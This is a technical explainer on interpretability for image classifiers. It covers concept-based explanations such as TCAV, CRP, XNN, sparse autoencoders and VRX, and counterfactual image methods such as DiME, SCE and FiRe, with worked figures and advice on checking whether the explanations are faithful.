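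Kim and colleagues tested the method on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in the image. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption was correct, and measured how well each network classified photographs without captions. The networks recognised cabs from the picture however often the captions were correct, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results, while people who saw heatmaps from the same networks could barely tell which of the two mattered more.

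The method also helped explain errors in a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Aneurysms are typical of a higher grade, but the aneurysm concept had a fairly high score for grade 1, and the network often classified grade 1 cases as grade 2.

A concept's direction represents whatever its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, probably because the example photographs showed suits. To test for a copyright tag, a developer should therefore use the same photographs with and without the tag, so that the two sets differ only in the tag. The resulting direction can also help to correct the classifier later. But someone must first think of the concept, just as someone must think of a group before measuring accuracy on it.

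### Extracting concepts without labels

*Automatic concept-based explanations* (ACE) removes the need to choose concepts in advance. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), a program cuts pictures of one class into segments, groups the segments that produce similar features in a network, discards the outliers and ranks the groups by TCAV score. The tool *ConceptExplainer* (2022) by default takes 50 pictures per class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It then sorts the roughly 7,250 segments into 10 groups.

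Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so it forms a group, and a developer would see that the network might be using the road. Grass that appears in only one picture is discarded as an outlier. A shortcut that appears in a small share of the pictures can be discarded for the same reason, and a small tag may never get its own segment.

*Concept relevance propagation* (CRP) uses the channels that the network already has, where a channel is one feature map in a layer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from LRP, which divides the output among the units of each earlier layer. CRP does the same but passes on only the relevance that flows through a chosen set of channels $\theta$:

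$$R_j = \sum_{i\in\theta} \frac{a_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'i}}\,R_i.$$

CRP splits the ordinary LRP heatmap into one heatmap for each channel in a layer, and these add up to the original. If two channels have relevance 6 and 2, the weights in the first channel's heatmap add up to 6. To show what a channel responds to, the program displays the pictures in which that channel had the most relevance, cropped to the relevant part.

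For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap was brightest on the head. CRP found channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but the most relevant concept was the dotted pattern on the body. The red-spot channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail. CRP can also trace a channel's relevance to channels in lower layers. In a picture of a bee-eater, it traced the relevance of an "animal on branch" channel to several channels, including those for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

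Achtibat and colleagues also used CRP to study how VGG-16, a network similar to VGG19, responds to a watermark. In a picture of a safe, several channels responded to pale lettering across the middle. The team set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and found that they helped the prediction but were not decisive. They then searched for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant, and found similar watermarks, some hard to see, in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would damage valid predictions.

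The relevance values come from LRP, which in Clark and colleagues' experiments gave a conspicuous watermark about the same weight whether or not the network had learned to use it. The values therefore need to be checked by setting the channels to zero, which measures the effect directly.

### Five concepts that reproduce the output

A single channel may respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may involve many channels. The *explainable neural network* (XNN) therefore learns new features that combine existing ones. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, attached it to a layer of VGG19 with 4,096 features and trained a separate XNN for each of 200 bird species. A small network compresses the 4,096 features, written $Z$, into five *x-features* $E_1,\dots,E_5$, and a weighted sum $v^\top E$ of these imitates the original score $\hat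 y$ for that species. The original network doesn't change. With weight penalties left out, training minimises

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(v^\top E^{(m)}-\hat y^{(m)}\big)^2+\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log(1+q\,Q_k)+\frac{\eta}{n(n-1)}\sum_{l\ne l'}\left(\frac{E_l^\top E_{l'}}{\lVert E_l\rVert\,\lVert E_{l'}\rVert}\right)^2$$

over $M$ training images, with $K = 4{,}096$, $n = 5$ and settings $\beta$, $q$ and $\eta$.

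The first term makes the XNN mimic the output. On its own, it allows a solution in which one x-feature copies $\hat y$ and explains nothing.

The second term prevents this by requiring a decoder to reconstruct the original features from the five new ones, where $Q_k$ is the average squared error for feature $k$. Reconstructing all 4,096 would fill the x-features with information irrelevant to the bird, so the logarithm reduces the penalty for large errors, which allows some features to be reconstructed poorly. With $q = 1$, reducing an error from 1 to 0 lowers the logarithm by 0.69, but reducing one from 100 to 99 lowers it by only 0.01.

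The third term keeps the concepts distinct. Here $E_l$ is the list of values that x-feature $l$ takes over the training images. The term is largest when two features have proportional lists and zero when they are never active together.

For a European goldfinch, one x-feature highlighted golden feathers and contributed 63 to the score, and another highlighted the red forehead and contributed 15. When Qi and colleagues replaced the original score with the imitation, the prediction stayed the same for 99.99% of test images of birds and 94.79% of test images of ten kinds of room. But a plain network trained only to copy the output did equally well (100.0% and 94.86%), so these figures don't show that the five concepts are good. XNN's concepts were more distinct, however. Each one's heatmap spread over about 7 of the 15 labelled parts of a bird, compared with about 11 for the plain network. Seven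 still seems like a lot, although six of the 15 parts lie close together on the head.

Another test kept only the highlighted areas of each picture and filled in the rest. The network then classified 84% of the birds correctly using XNN's five heatmaps and 67% using a single ordinary heatmap, compared with 88% on the full pictures. Five heatmaps may leave more of the bird visible than one, which could explain part of the difference.

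*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a known failure of XNN, which tends to learn two features as one concept when either is enough for the prediction. Suppose that three pictures of a class show feature A and three others show feature B. A single x-feature that is active in all six pictures reproduces the output perfectly, and the third term adds no penalty. Only the reconstruction term favours separating A from B, and the logarithm lets it ignore some features. For downy woodpeckers, one x-feature highlighted the red spot on the head of males, but a different area on females, which have no red spot.

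The Oregon State team found this failure in many of its experiments. It is particularly harmful for debugging, because a horse and a copyright tag could merge into one concept in the same way. A developer would then have to notice that the concept highlights the animal in some pictures and the corner in others. The team saw no reliable way to measure whether a concept is pure, so in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) it asked people to name what the x-features highlighted. In another study, XNN's pictures still helped people tell similar seagulls apart.

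### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) avoids squeezing everything into five concepts by learning thousands, of which only a few are active in any one image. It turns a list of network features $x$ into a longer list of *latents* $z$ and then reconstructs $x$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b.$$

Training an SAE reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most latents at zero, either with a penalty or by allowing only the $K$ largest to stay active. Because this objective does not include a class score, the latents show what the network represents, but a further step, such as setting a latent to zero, is needed to test whether a prediction depends on it. *CFM* (2026) applies an SAE to each image patch separately, which gives each concept its own heatmap. It uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match images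 with captions, and reports that noise in CLIP's patch features makes the concepts worse.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways SAEs can fail. One concept can split across several latents, a general latent can stay inactive in some cases where specialised latents activate instead, and concepts that often occur together can merge into one latent.

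To measure how well latents correspond to concepts, the researchers first match latents with properties that people have labelled. For each property, a program picks the latent that best coincides with it, sets aside the images that latent accounts for, and repeats this on the remaining images until the match stops improving. The researchers then make pairs of synthetic images that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the latents matched to "striped belly" should switch on and those matched to "plain belly" should switch off.

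In tests on CLIP and DINOv2, another general-purpose vision network, larger SAEs matched the labels better but often responded less correctly to the edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number of latents. Only their own two measures reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones with random weights. One limitation is that the matching combines latents only with "or", so a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies cannot be combined to mean "striped belly".

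*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which mainly studies language models, made a similar comparison by showing the images that activate rare SAE latents for CLIP. In two of the four layers, some latents had a clearer meaning in trained SAEs than in random ones, but many in the other two layers remained ambiguous. Together, these results are a reason to test an SAE's concepts as strictly as heatmaps, but they don't show whether SAEs find the shortcuts a classifier relies on.

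### Names and completeness

TCAV describes a network in words that people chose, so its results are easy to understand but limited to what people think of. The Oregon State team deliberately avoided human concepts because a network may not reason as people do, in which case those concepts could mislead, and because it may have learned something people have no word for. Someone still has to interpret extracted concepts, however. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that names such as "red spot" reflect their subjective understanding of the example pictures.

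Yang and Wang (2024), in *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, tried to combine the two approaches. A language model lists attributes of a class, such as a dog's wet nose, and a search engine or image generator supplies 5 to 30 pictures of each. The program passes these pictures through the classifier and assigns every training image to the attribute whose pictures have the most similar features. It deletes attributes that few training images are assigned to and asks the language model for more detail about those with many. The result is a tree of attributes adapted to the classifier. However, similar features don't prove that a prediction depends on the attribute, and a language model is unlikely to list incidental cues, such as a copyright tag on pictures of horses.

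A set of concepts is *complete* if the classifier's output can be computed from those concepts alone. TCAV doesn't test for completeness, so "striped" can have a perfect score for zebras while an untested concept has a larger effect. XNN has completeness built into its first term, but the merged woodpecker concept shows that a complete explanation can still be confusing. With CRP, a developer can add up the relevance of the displayed channels and see how much of the total they leave out.

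### A graph of concepts

XNN adds its concepts together, so it cannot represent that a wheel belongs below a door. *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduces the visual reasoning explanation (VRX), which arranges concepts in a graph that includes their positions.

VRX first finds the most important concepts of each class, four in the published examples, by running ACE on the areas that Grad-CAM highlights. Without this filter, ACE mostly found pieces of background when it had only 50 pictures of ambulances. The filter also keeps any feature that Grad-CAM misses, like the printed character on the chest X-rays, out of the graph.

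For a new picture, VRX builds one graph per candidate class. Each node represents one of the class's concepts and holds the network's features for the segment that best matches that concept. If a concept is absent, its node holds a placeholder. Every node has an edge to every other node, so a graph with four concepts has 12 edges. Each edge $j \to i$ holds the positions $p_{ji}$ of the two concepts' segments and a learned weight $e^c_{ji}$, which determines how much concept $j$ influences concept $i$ for class $c$.

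A *graph network* then updates the features $u_i$ of each node with those of its neighbours:

$$u_i' = W_1u_i+\sum_{j\ne i}W_3\big[\,e^c_{ji}W_2u_j,\ p_{ji}\,\big],$$

where the brackets join two lists and training sets the matrices $W$. After three such updates, every node has 32 numbers and every edge has 5, which makes $4\times32+12\times5=188$ numbers per class. One linear layer turns the numbers for all the classes into class scores. Training minimises the absolute difference between these outputs and the original classifier's. It also hides a random concept in the pictures from time to time, so that the imitation has to match the classifier on incomplete objects too. According to *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, the team used 400 training and 900 test pictures per class.

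The contribution of a node or edge is its numbers multiplied by the derivatives of the class score with respect to those numbers. A positive contribution supports the class, and a negative one counts against it.

### A fire engine classified as an ambulance

Xception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified one picture of a fire engine as an ambulance, and VRX's imitation of Xception made the same mistake. The wheels and one other concept contributed negatively in the graph for "fire engine", while two concepts contributed positively in the graph for "ambulance". This suggests that the wheels were unlike those of the fire engines in the training data and shifted the prediction towards "ambulance".

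If so, better wheels should correct the error, and changes elsewhere should not. Ge and colleagues edited the picture in three ways and ran Xception on the edited versions.

| Edit | Xception's prediction |
|---|---|
| Wheels from another fire engine, where they had a high contribution | Fire engine |
| Random patches in place of the wheels | Still wrong |
| One of the two well-matched concepts, taken from another fire engine | Still wrong |

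They repeated the experiment on 119 misclassified pictures. The classifier still got 5 wrong after the edits that VRX suggested, compared with 117 after random patches and 115 after replacing well-matched concepts.

The difference is large, but the two controls were weak. A random patch adds no evidence of a fire engine, and replacing a good bumper with another good bumper adds little. A stronger control would paste an equally typical part into a place chosen using an ordinary heatmap. The edits also relied on the correct answer and changed the pictures rather than Xception, so they tested the diagnosis but did not repair the model.

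When an edge rather than a node is responsible, the corresponding test is to move the part. The team moved the wheels of a correctly classified fire engine into the sky. The contributions of the three edges from the wheels fell from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between −0.1 and −0.34, and the probability of "fire engine" fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

The contributions of single nodes are harder to interpret. In one picture of an ambulance, replacing concept 2 with a poor example lowered its contribution from 15.75 to −2.79. The contribution of concept 1 also fell, from 10.43 to −5.39, although that part of the picture was unchanged. This is probably because each update mixes a node's features with those of all the others. A negative contribution may therefore come from a neighbouring concept, and the only way to tell which concept is responsible is to replace each one separately.

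### From a diagnosis to new training data

One experiment did change the classifier. Ge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 pictures each of toy buses, military vehicles and tanks, with each class in a different pose. On a test set with all three poses for each class, it classified 50% of the images correctly. For a military vehicle misclassified as a tank, the four concepts contributed positively to "military", but the edges, which represent their arrangement, contributed −3.41 in total. This suggested that the pose had caused the error.

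The team then added 450 pictures of military vehicles to the training data. Accuracy rose to 60% when these covered all three poses but stayed at 50% when they repeated the original pose, so the improvement came from the variety of poses rather than the number of pictures.

This supports the diagnosis, although the researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for. The graph's numbers also don't fully account for the error. For "tank", the edges contributed +2.06, but three of the four concepts contributed about −3.9 each, and those concept contributions alone would favour "military". The scores depend on the other classes' graphs too, so a developer who reads only two graphs may miss part of the explanation.

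### When the imitation differs from the original

XNN and VRX each explain a second model trained to copy the original classifier. The copy can give the same answers for different reasons. If every horse in the training pictures has a tag, a classifier that uses only the tag and a copy that uses only the horse's head will agree on all of those pictures. The explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful to the original classifier.

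VRX reduces this risk in two ways. Its nodes contain the original network's own features, and its training forces the two models to agree even when some concepts are hidden. By contrast, the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes an imitation that needs no access to the original's internals, which leaves it freer to reach the same output in another way. But VRX can hide only the concepts it has found, so hiding them does not help with a tag that is missing from the graph. Ge and colleagues chart the two models' predictions with and without hidden concepts, but give no overall rate of agreement.

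A developer can look for such differences by making the same edit for both models and comparing how their outputs change, for example when the tag is removed. The fire engine experiment is convincing on this point because Xception itself classified the edited pictures. If the imitation had been wrong about the wheels, replacing them would probably not have corrected the prediction.

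## Making and checking counterfactual images

In the fire engine experiment, the researchers used a concept graph to identify the wheels, then decided what to paste over them. Methods for making counterfactual images search for the edit automatically. The developer names a target class, and the difference between the original image and the counterfactual is the explanation.

### Why closeness is not enough

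For an image $x$ and a target class $y'$, the task is

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x')=y'\ \text{ and }\ x'\in\mathcal M,$$

where $d$ measures how much the image has changed and $\mathcal M$ is the set of realistic images, known as the *data manifold*. In practice, as Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, programs often turn the class requirement into a penalty and minimise

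$$\lambda\,\ell\big(f(x'),y'\big)+d(x,x'),$$

where $\ell$ is large when the classifier gives the target class a low confidence. A larger $\lambda$ makes a change of class more likely but also allows a bigger edit.

Realism is the hard part, because nobody can write down a formula for $\mathcal M$. Without it, the search finds useless answers. Suppose a linear classifier takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs between 0 and 1. Its score is $w\cdot x+b$, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Now raise each input that has a positive weight by $\eta$ and lower all the others by $\eta$. The score rises by

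$$\eta\sum_i|w_i| = 150{,}528\times0.01\times\eta\approx1{,}505\,\eta.$$

A shift of $\eta\approx0.0033$ therefore moves the score by 5. With two classes, that could raise the confidence in the target from 8% to 92%. Neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file are 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart, so each input changes by less than one grey level. The edited picture meets the class requirement and is extremely close to the original, but nobody can see a difference.

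Deep networks aren't linear, but the same recipe works on them if the signs of the gradient replace the signs of the weights. This is the *fast gradient sign method*, a standard way to make adversarial perturbations.

Confining an edit to fewer inputs helps because each one must then change more to have the same effect. By the same arithmetic, if only 5% of the inputs may change, each has to move by about 0.066, or 17 grey levels, which can be visible but may still look like noise.

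### Copying from real images

One way to keep the content realistic is to take it from a real picture of the target class, as *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal et al., 2019) does. Its method tries replacing each cell of the classifier's feature map with each cell from the other picture's map, keeps the replacement that raises the target class's score most, and repeats until the predicted class changes. On a 7 by 7 grid, the first round compares $49\times49=2{,}401$ replacements.

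The result is easy to describe, for example by saying that the classifier would choose the other species if this bird's head looked like that bird's. But the two birds may differ in size or pose, and a different second picture may give a different explanation. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) adds that such searches frequently fail to converge and that the pictures are often hard to interpret. Because the swap takes place inside the network, the developer should also paste the actual pixels and run the classifier on the resulting picture.

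*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a more recent method that copies pixel values instead of whole regions. To change a brain scan from "no tumour" to "tumour", the program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour". It lists the pixel values in a sufficient or complete region that ReX has already computed for that scan. It then places a small rectangle on the original scan and moves the values inside it step by step towards the listed ones until the class changes. If the class doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. Finally, it smooths the outline.

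With complete regions, this changed the class of 85% of 560 brain scans while staying within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. LPIPS compares two images using a neural network's features and is meant to match human judgement. The method also changed the class of 67% of 277 skin lesion pictures within a distance of 0.48. Two methods that use generative models needed larger changes, but at larger distances they succeeded on more of the skin pictures. Pasting the other picture's region in directly often replaced the whole lesion.

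The method uses no second neural network that could bias the explanation. However, a rectangle with the pixel values of a tumour may not look like a tumour, and the classifier may be responding to an unfamiliar patch. Filling the same rectangle with values from another healthy scan would be a useful control.

### Moving through a generator's latent space

Most other methods rely on a *generator* $G$, a network trained to produce realistic images from a list of numbers called a latent code. An encoder finds a code $z$ for the original image. The program then searches for a small change $\delta$ such that the classifier puts the generated image $G(z+\delta)$ in the target class. If $G$ was trained to produce faces, for example, most small changes to the code give another face instead of noise.

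StylEx (2021) uses a StyleGAN2 generator and searches its style coordinates, which tend to control one visible property each, for those that affect the classifier's output. *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (2022), by Khorram and Li of the Oregon State team, learns to transform images' latent codes from one class to another, with the condition that transforming back should recover the original. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the encoder in such a method is separate from the classifier, so it may represent the image by properties that the classifier doesn't use.

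Their own method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the classifier's features instead. In the last layer, the boundary between two classes is a flat surface, where $w\cdot z+b=0$ and $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights. The method moves the features $z_s$ of the image straight across this surface:

$$z_k = z_s-2k\,\frac{w\cdot z_s+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

At $k=0.5$ the two classes have equal scores, and at $k=1$ their scores have swapped. If the original class leads by 4 at $k=0$, the target leads by 0.8 at $k=0.6$. A generator turns $z_k$ into an image, so a developer can watch the image change as $k$ grows.

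Using a generator to make counterfactual images doesn't rule out adversarial perturbations. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained their generator to keep the counterfactual close to the original, it learned to return nearly the same image with imperceptible noise that changed the predicted class. They replaced this goal with one that keeps the ratios of distances between images similar to the ratios of distances between their features.

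### Guiding a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* is a generator trained to remove noise. The noisy version of an image $x$ at step $t$ is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. The model removes the noise in many small steps and fills in plausible detail as it does so.

DiME, from 2022, was the first counterfactual method to use such a model. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), whose *MaskDiME* builds on it, describe the procedure:

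1. Add noise to the original image, up to step 60 of 200, which removes detail but keeps the overall layout.
2. Estimate the clean image that the current noisy one would lead to, because the classifier was trained on clean images.
3. Compute a loss on this estimate. It is high if the classifier gives the target class a low confidence or if the estimate differs from the original in its pixels or features.
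4. Remove a little noise while shifting the result in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

In symbols, step 4 draws the next image from

$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(z_t)-\Sigma(z_t)\nabla L,\ \Sigma(z_t)\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the model's own mean and variance and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. Without $\nabla L$, this would be ordinary image generation.

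DiME gets each clean estimate by running all the remaining denoising steps. When it starts at step 60, it runs $60+59+\dots+1=1{,}830$ steps per counterfactual. FastDiME instead estimates the clean image in one step by solving the noise equation for $x$, with the model's prediction in place of $\epsilon$. This is much faster but less accurate.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (ACE) comes from the same group as DiME. An unrelated concept method is also called ACE, but below the name always means the counterfactual method. ACE runs an adversarial attack, but adds noise to the image and removes it before the classifier processes the image. Changes that don't survive denoising have little effect on the output, so the attack has to find larger and more meaningful ones. ACE then restores the original pixels wherever the edit was unimportant.

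Latent variants such as LDCE run the diffusion model on a compressed version of the image. This takes less computation, but compressing and decompressing the image slightly changes even the unedited parts.

### Smoother gradients

All these diffusion methods follow the classifier's gradient, which is often a poor guide. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's output can have accidental local bumps even among realistic images. A search for the smallest change will tend to find one of these bumps.

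The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) trains a second network to imitate the classifier. The training includes adversarial perturbations and blends of two images, which gives the imitation smoother gradients. SCE follows these gradients but stops only when the original classifier changes its output. The researchers tested each component of the method on synthetic pictures of a square on a grey background. The full method changed the class of 100% of the pictures, but without smoothing it changed only 2%. Without the diffusion model, it changed 48.5%, and more than half of those changes were adversarial by the researchers' measure.

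*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) combines the same idea with large pretrained generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, so developers needn't train a generator for each dataset. Zeid and Bender also compared several sources of gradients for a ResNet-18 that recognises blond hair in CelebA, a collection of portraits. They measured what share of the class changes also occurred in a second, smoothed copy of the classifier. It was 44% with plain gradients, 55% with integrated gradients, 80% with SmoothGrad and 87% with the smooth imitation. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the test network was trained in much the same way as the imitation, so SmoothGrad's result is better evidence that smoothing itself helps.

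### Masks, flows and concepts

MaskDiME limits which pixels can change. At each step, it selects those with the largest classifier gradients, for example the top 5% for smiles, and resets the rest to the original image. The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) compares the feature statistics of edited and real images, and lower is better. With the fast one-step estimate and stronger guidance but no mask, the FID was 15.9. A fixed mask lowered it to 4.2, and the adaptive mask, which is reselected at each step, lowered it to 0.7. MaskDiME is also over 30 times faster than DiME.

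*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the diffusion model with a related generator based on *flow matching*, which learns the direction from noise to a clean image. FiRe mixes the image with noise once, 60 to 40, then revises the mixture up to 15 times at the same noise level, stopping once confidence in the target class reaches 85%. On larger CelebA portraits, 20% noise allowed too little change, and only 87% of the images changed class, while 80% noise raised FID from 2.0 to 12.6.

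FiRe is about three times as fast as MaskDiME, taking about 6 minutes for 1,000 small portraits, but training its generator for these portraits took 20 hours on four processors. A developer who already has a suitable diffusion model would need to make close to 100,000 counterfactuals before FiRe saved more time than its training took.

In *CLEAR*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply flow matching to compressed images. The generator pulls the image in a direction $v$, towards a realistic result, and the classifier pulls it in a direction $u$, towards the target class. When they conflict, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ along $v$ and a part $u_\perp$ at right angles to it, and weakens only the first:

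$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\!\big(1,\,-2\cos(u,v)\big).$$

With $v=(1,0)$ and $u=(-7,24)$, the cosine is −0.28 and $\beta$ is 0.56, so $\hat u$ is about $(-3.1,24)$. CLEAR also restores the original pixels outside the edited region, which removes the changes that compression caused there.

These masks come from the same gradients and Grad-CAM heatmaps that can miss a feature. If the classifier uses the brightness of the whole picture, an edit limited to 5% of the pixels can't show it. FiRe and CLEAR also keep only the largest connected region of the heatmap, so they could discard a small tag in the corner and keep the mouth.

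C-VCE, a method by Oueslati and colleagues, puts a layer of labelled concepts such as "smiling" and "young" inside the denoising network. The user switches a concept on or off, and the network generates the matching image. A user who suspects that a separate classifier relies on one of these concepts can test this by switching that concept and running the classifier on the result. The method doesn't discover what the classifier relies on, because the user chooses the edit.

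### Comparing methods on the same images

Many published tables copy older methods' results from earlier papers. No comparable results existed for the chest X-rays in CheXpert, so the FiRe team ran every method on the same images with the same DenseNet-121 classifier. The task was to remove a pacemaker from the image, since a classifier can use it as a shortcut.

| Method | Class changed | FID (lower is better) | Pixel difference (lower is better) | Feature similarity (higher is better) |
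|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.7% | 51.7 | 0.088 | 0.902 |
| FastDiME | 100% | 29.2 | 0.058 | 0.927 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 22.0 | 0.053 | 0.935 |
| FiRe | 100% | 17.4 | 0.049 | 0.951 |

The newer methods make smaller and more realistic edits. But an invisible adversarial perturbation would also score well in all four columns, so the table doesn't show which method best explains the classifier.

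Bender and colleagues measured this more directly. They added a copyright tag to CelebA portraits so that it correlated with smiling, and trained a ResNet-18 to recognise smiles. To detect adversarial edits, they trained a second network to imitate the classifier and checked whether each counterfactual also changed the second network's output. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third.

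| Method | Class changed | Of these, confirmed by the new network | Confirmed changes among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34% | 56% | 19% |
| DiME | 89% | 12% | 11% |
| FastDiME | 58% | 15% | 9% |
| SCE | 94% | 100% | 94% |

DiME changed the class of most images, but few of its edits worked on the new network. SCE's lead is probably exaggerated, because SCE searches with an imitation of the classifier and the test uses another one. The lead also depends on the task. On ordinary portraits without tags, ACE produced a confirmed change for 97% of all images, DiME for 91% and SCE for 75%. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, SCE reached 53% and FastDiME 47%.

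The most worrying result comes from the pictures of squares, where the network had learned to use the brightness of the background. DiME changed the class of 32% of the pictures, but the background was never the main thing it changed, so a developer who used DiME would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Confirming the change of class

A developer should save the counterfactual as an image file, reload it and run the original classifier on it, because saving rounds pixels to whole grey levels, which can undo a very small edit. If the method uses an encoder and a generator, the developer should also pass the original image through both without an edit and run the classifier on the result. If this alone changes the class, the visible edit does not explain the change.

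The classifier's confidence in the new class also matters, because an image at 51% may return to its old class after a tiny further change. If the class changes but the two images look identical, the edit is almost certainly adversarial. The new-network test helps with less obvious cases, but it isn't conclusive, because the new network imitates the original and may have missed a narrow feature that the original really uses.

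If a search finds no counterfactual image, the cause may be the search method. Published success rates for turning photographs of sorrel horses into zebras range from 0% for DiME to 99.7% for MaskDiME.

### Measuring size and realism

Each common measure has a weakness that matters for debugging.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference or LPIPS | Compares the original and the counterfactual | Adversarial noise gets an excellent value |
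| FID | Compares the statistics of edited and real images | Large unchanged areas make the value look better |
| Attributes changed | Counts labelled properties that differ, such as age or glasses | Properties that nobody labelled, such as a tag |
| Sparsity | Checks whether one property changed much more than the others | A single change can still be the wrong one |

To reduce the problem with FID, ACE's developers introduced a version of the metric that compares edited images from one half of the dataset with unedited images from the other half.

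For sparsity, Bender and colleagues write $\Delta$ for the list of changes in all properties and compute

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }|\Delta|\text{ without its largest entry}}{\text{largest entry of }|\Delta|}.$$

If "smiling" changes by 4, sparsity is 0.95 when the other properties change by 0.2 on average and 0.5 when they change by 2. Bender and colleagues prefer one decisive change to several faint ones, even when the faint ones add up to less. When a face is close to the boundary between smiling and serious, the smallest edit that crosses it may change only scattered, unrelated pixels, and a clear change to the mouth would be more informative.

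Unrealistic counterfactuals are often easy to spot. In Oueslati and colleagues' comparison, an older latent diffusion method gave smiling faces glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin. On the brain scans, a generative adversarial network changed the class of most images, but its counterfactuals all looked much alike, apparently because it had learned a single transformation that worked everywhere. This similarity can't be seen in a single counterfactual, so it helps to compare a few dozen side by side.

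Realism isn't the goal in itself, though. A crude picture that exposes a shortcut is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't.

### Looking for a second reason

One counterfactual usually shows only one of a classifier's reasons for a prediction. The simplest way to find others is to repeat the search with different random noise. Bender and colleagues measure the variety of two results as $1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)$. The value is 0 if both edits change the same properties in the same proportions, and 1 if one changes only the mouth and the other only the tag.

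In the experiment with the planted tag, repeated runs of ACE, DiME and FastDiME gave almost the same edit, with values of at most 0.02. SCE reached 0.31 because it blocks the changes it has already made. Zeid and Bender's version adds up the differences between the original and all earlier counterfactuals and keeps the next search out of the areas that changed.

For one smiling face, SCE found two edits that lowered the classifier's score for smiling. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black without touching the mouth. If the classifier relied only on the shape of the mouth, the outline should not have changed its score.

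Variety can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues measured the average LPIPS distance between five runs and got 0.21 for DiME, 0.04 for MaskDiME and 0.02 for ACE. They attribute much of DiME's distance to changes in irrelevant parts of the background. If a classifier has only one reason for its decision, blocking that reason may make the search produce adversarial noise, so every further counterfactual needs the same checks as the first. Blocking an area also blocks every property in it, so once the search has changed the colour of the hair, it can't test the texture.

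### Changes that come from the generator

Generators learn which properties occur together. If few women in the training portraits have beards, an edit that adds a beard may also make the face more masculine. A developer can't tell from the result which change affected the classifier.

Suppose a counterfactual for a blond woman has darker hair and a beard. The developer can separate the two changes by making each one alone. Here are invented results for two classifiers:

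| Photograph | Confidence in "blond", classifier A | Confidence in "blond", classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Darker hair only | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Beard only | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The same counterfactual image would be valid for both classifier A and classifier B. Classifier A uses hair colour, and the generator adds the beard. Classifier B relies mostly on a shortcut.

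Some published findings still need this test. Bender and colleagues found counterfactuals for blond hair that also changed the person's apparent gender, and took them as evidence of a shortcut. Zeid and Bender's counterfactuals for high-resolution portraits changed eye colour along with hair colour, which they interpreted as identifying a confounder. Both explanations are plausible, since blond hair correlates with gender and eye colour in the data. But a generator can learn the same correlations, and Stable Diffusion 3 has presumably been trained on many images of blond people with blue eyes. Changing only the eyes and running the classifier again would show whether it relies on eye colour.

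A generator can also make a shortcut harder to find. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women in CelebA, where this combination is rare. An older method called L-DVCE succeeded in 75% of cases, according to a separate classifier, though often with visible flaws. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% and otherwise left the beard out. They count this in C-VCE's favour because its images stay consistent with the data, but it's a serious weakness for debugging. If a classifier used beards to recognise men, C-VCE would produce almost no bearded women to test it on, and the developer might conclude that beards don't matter.

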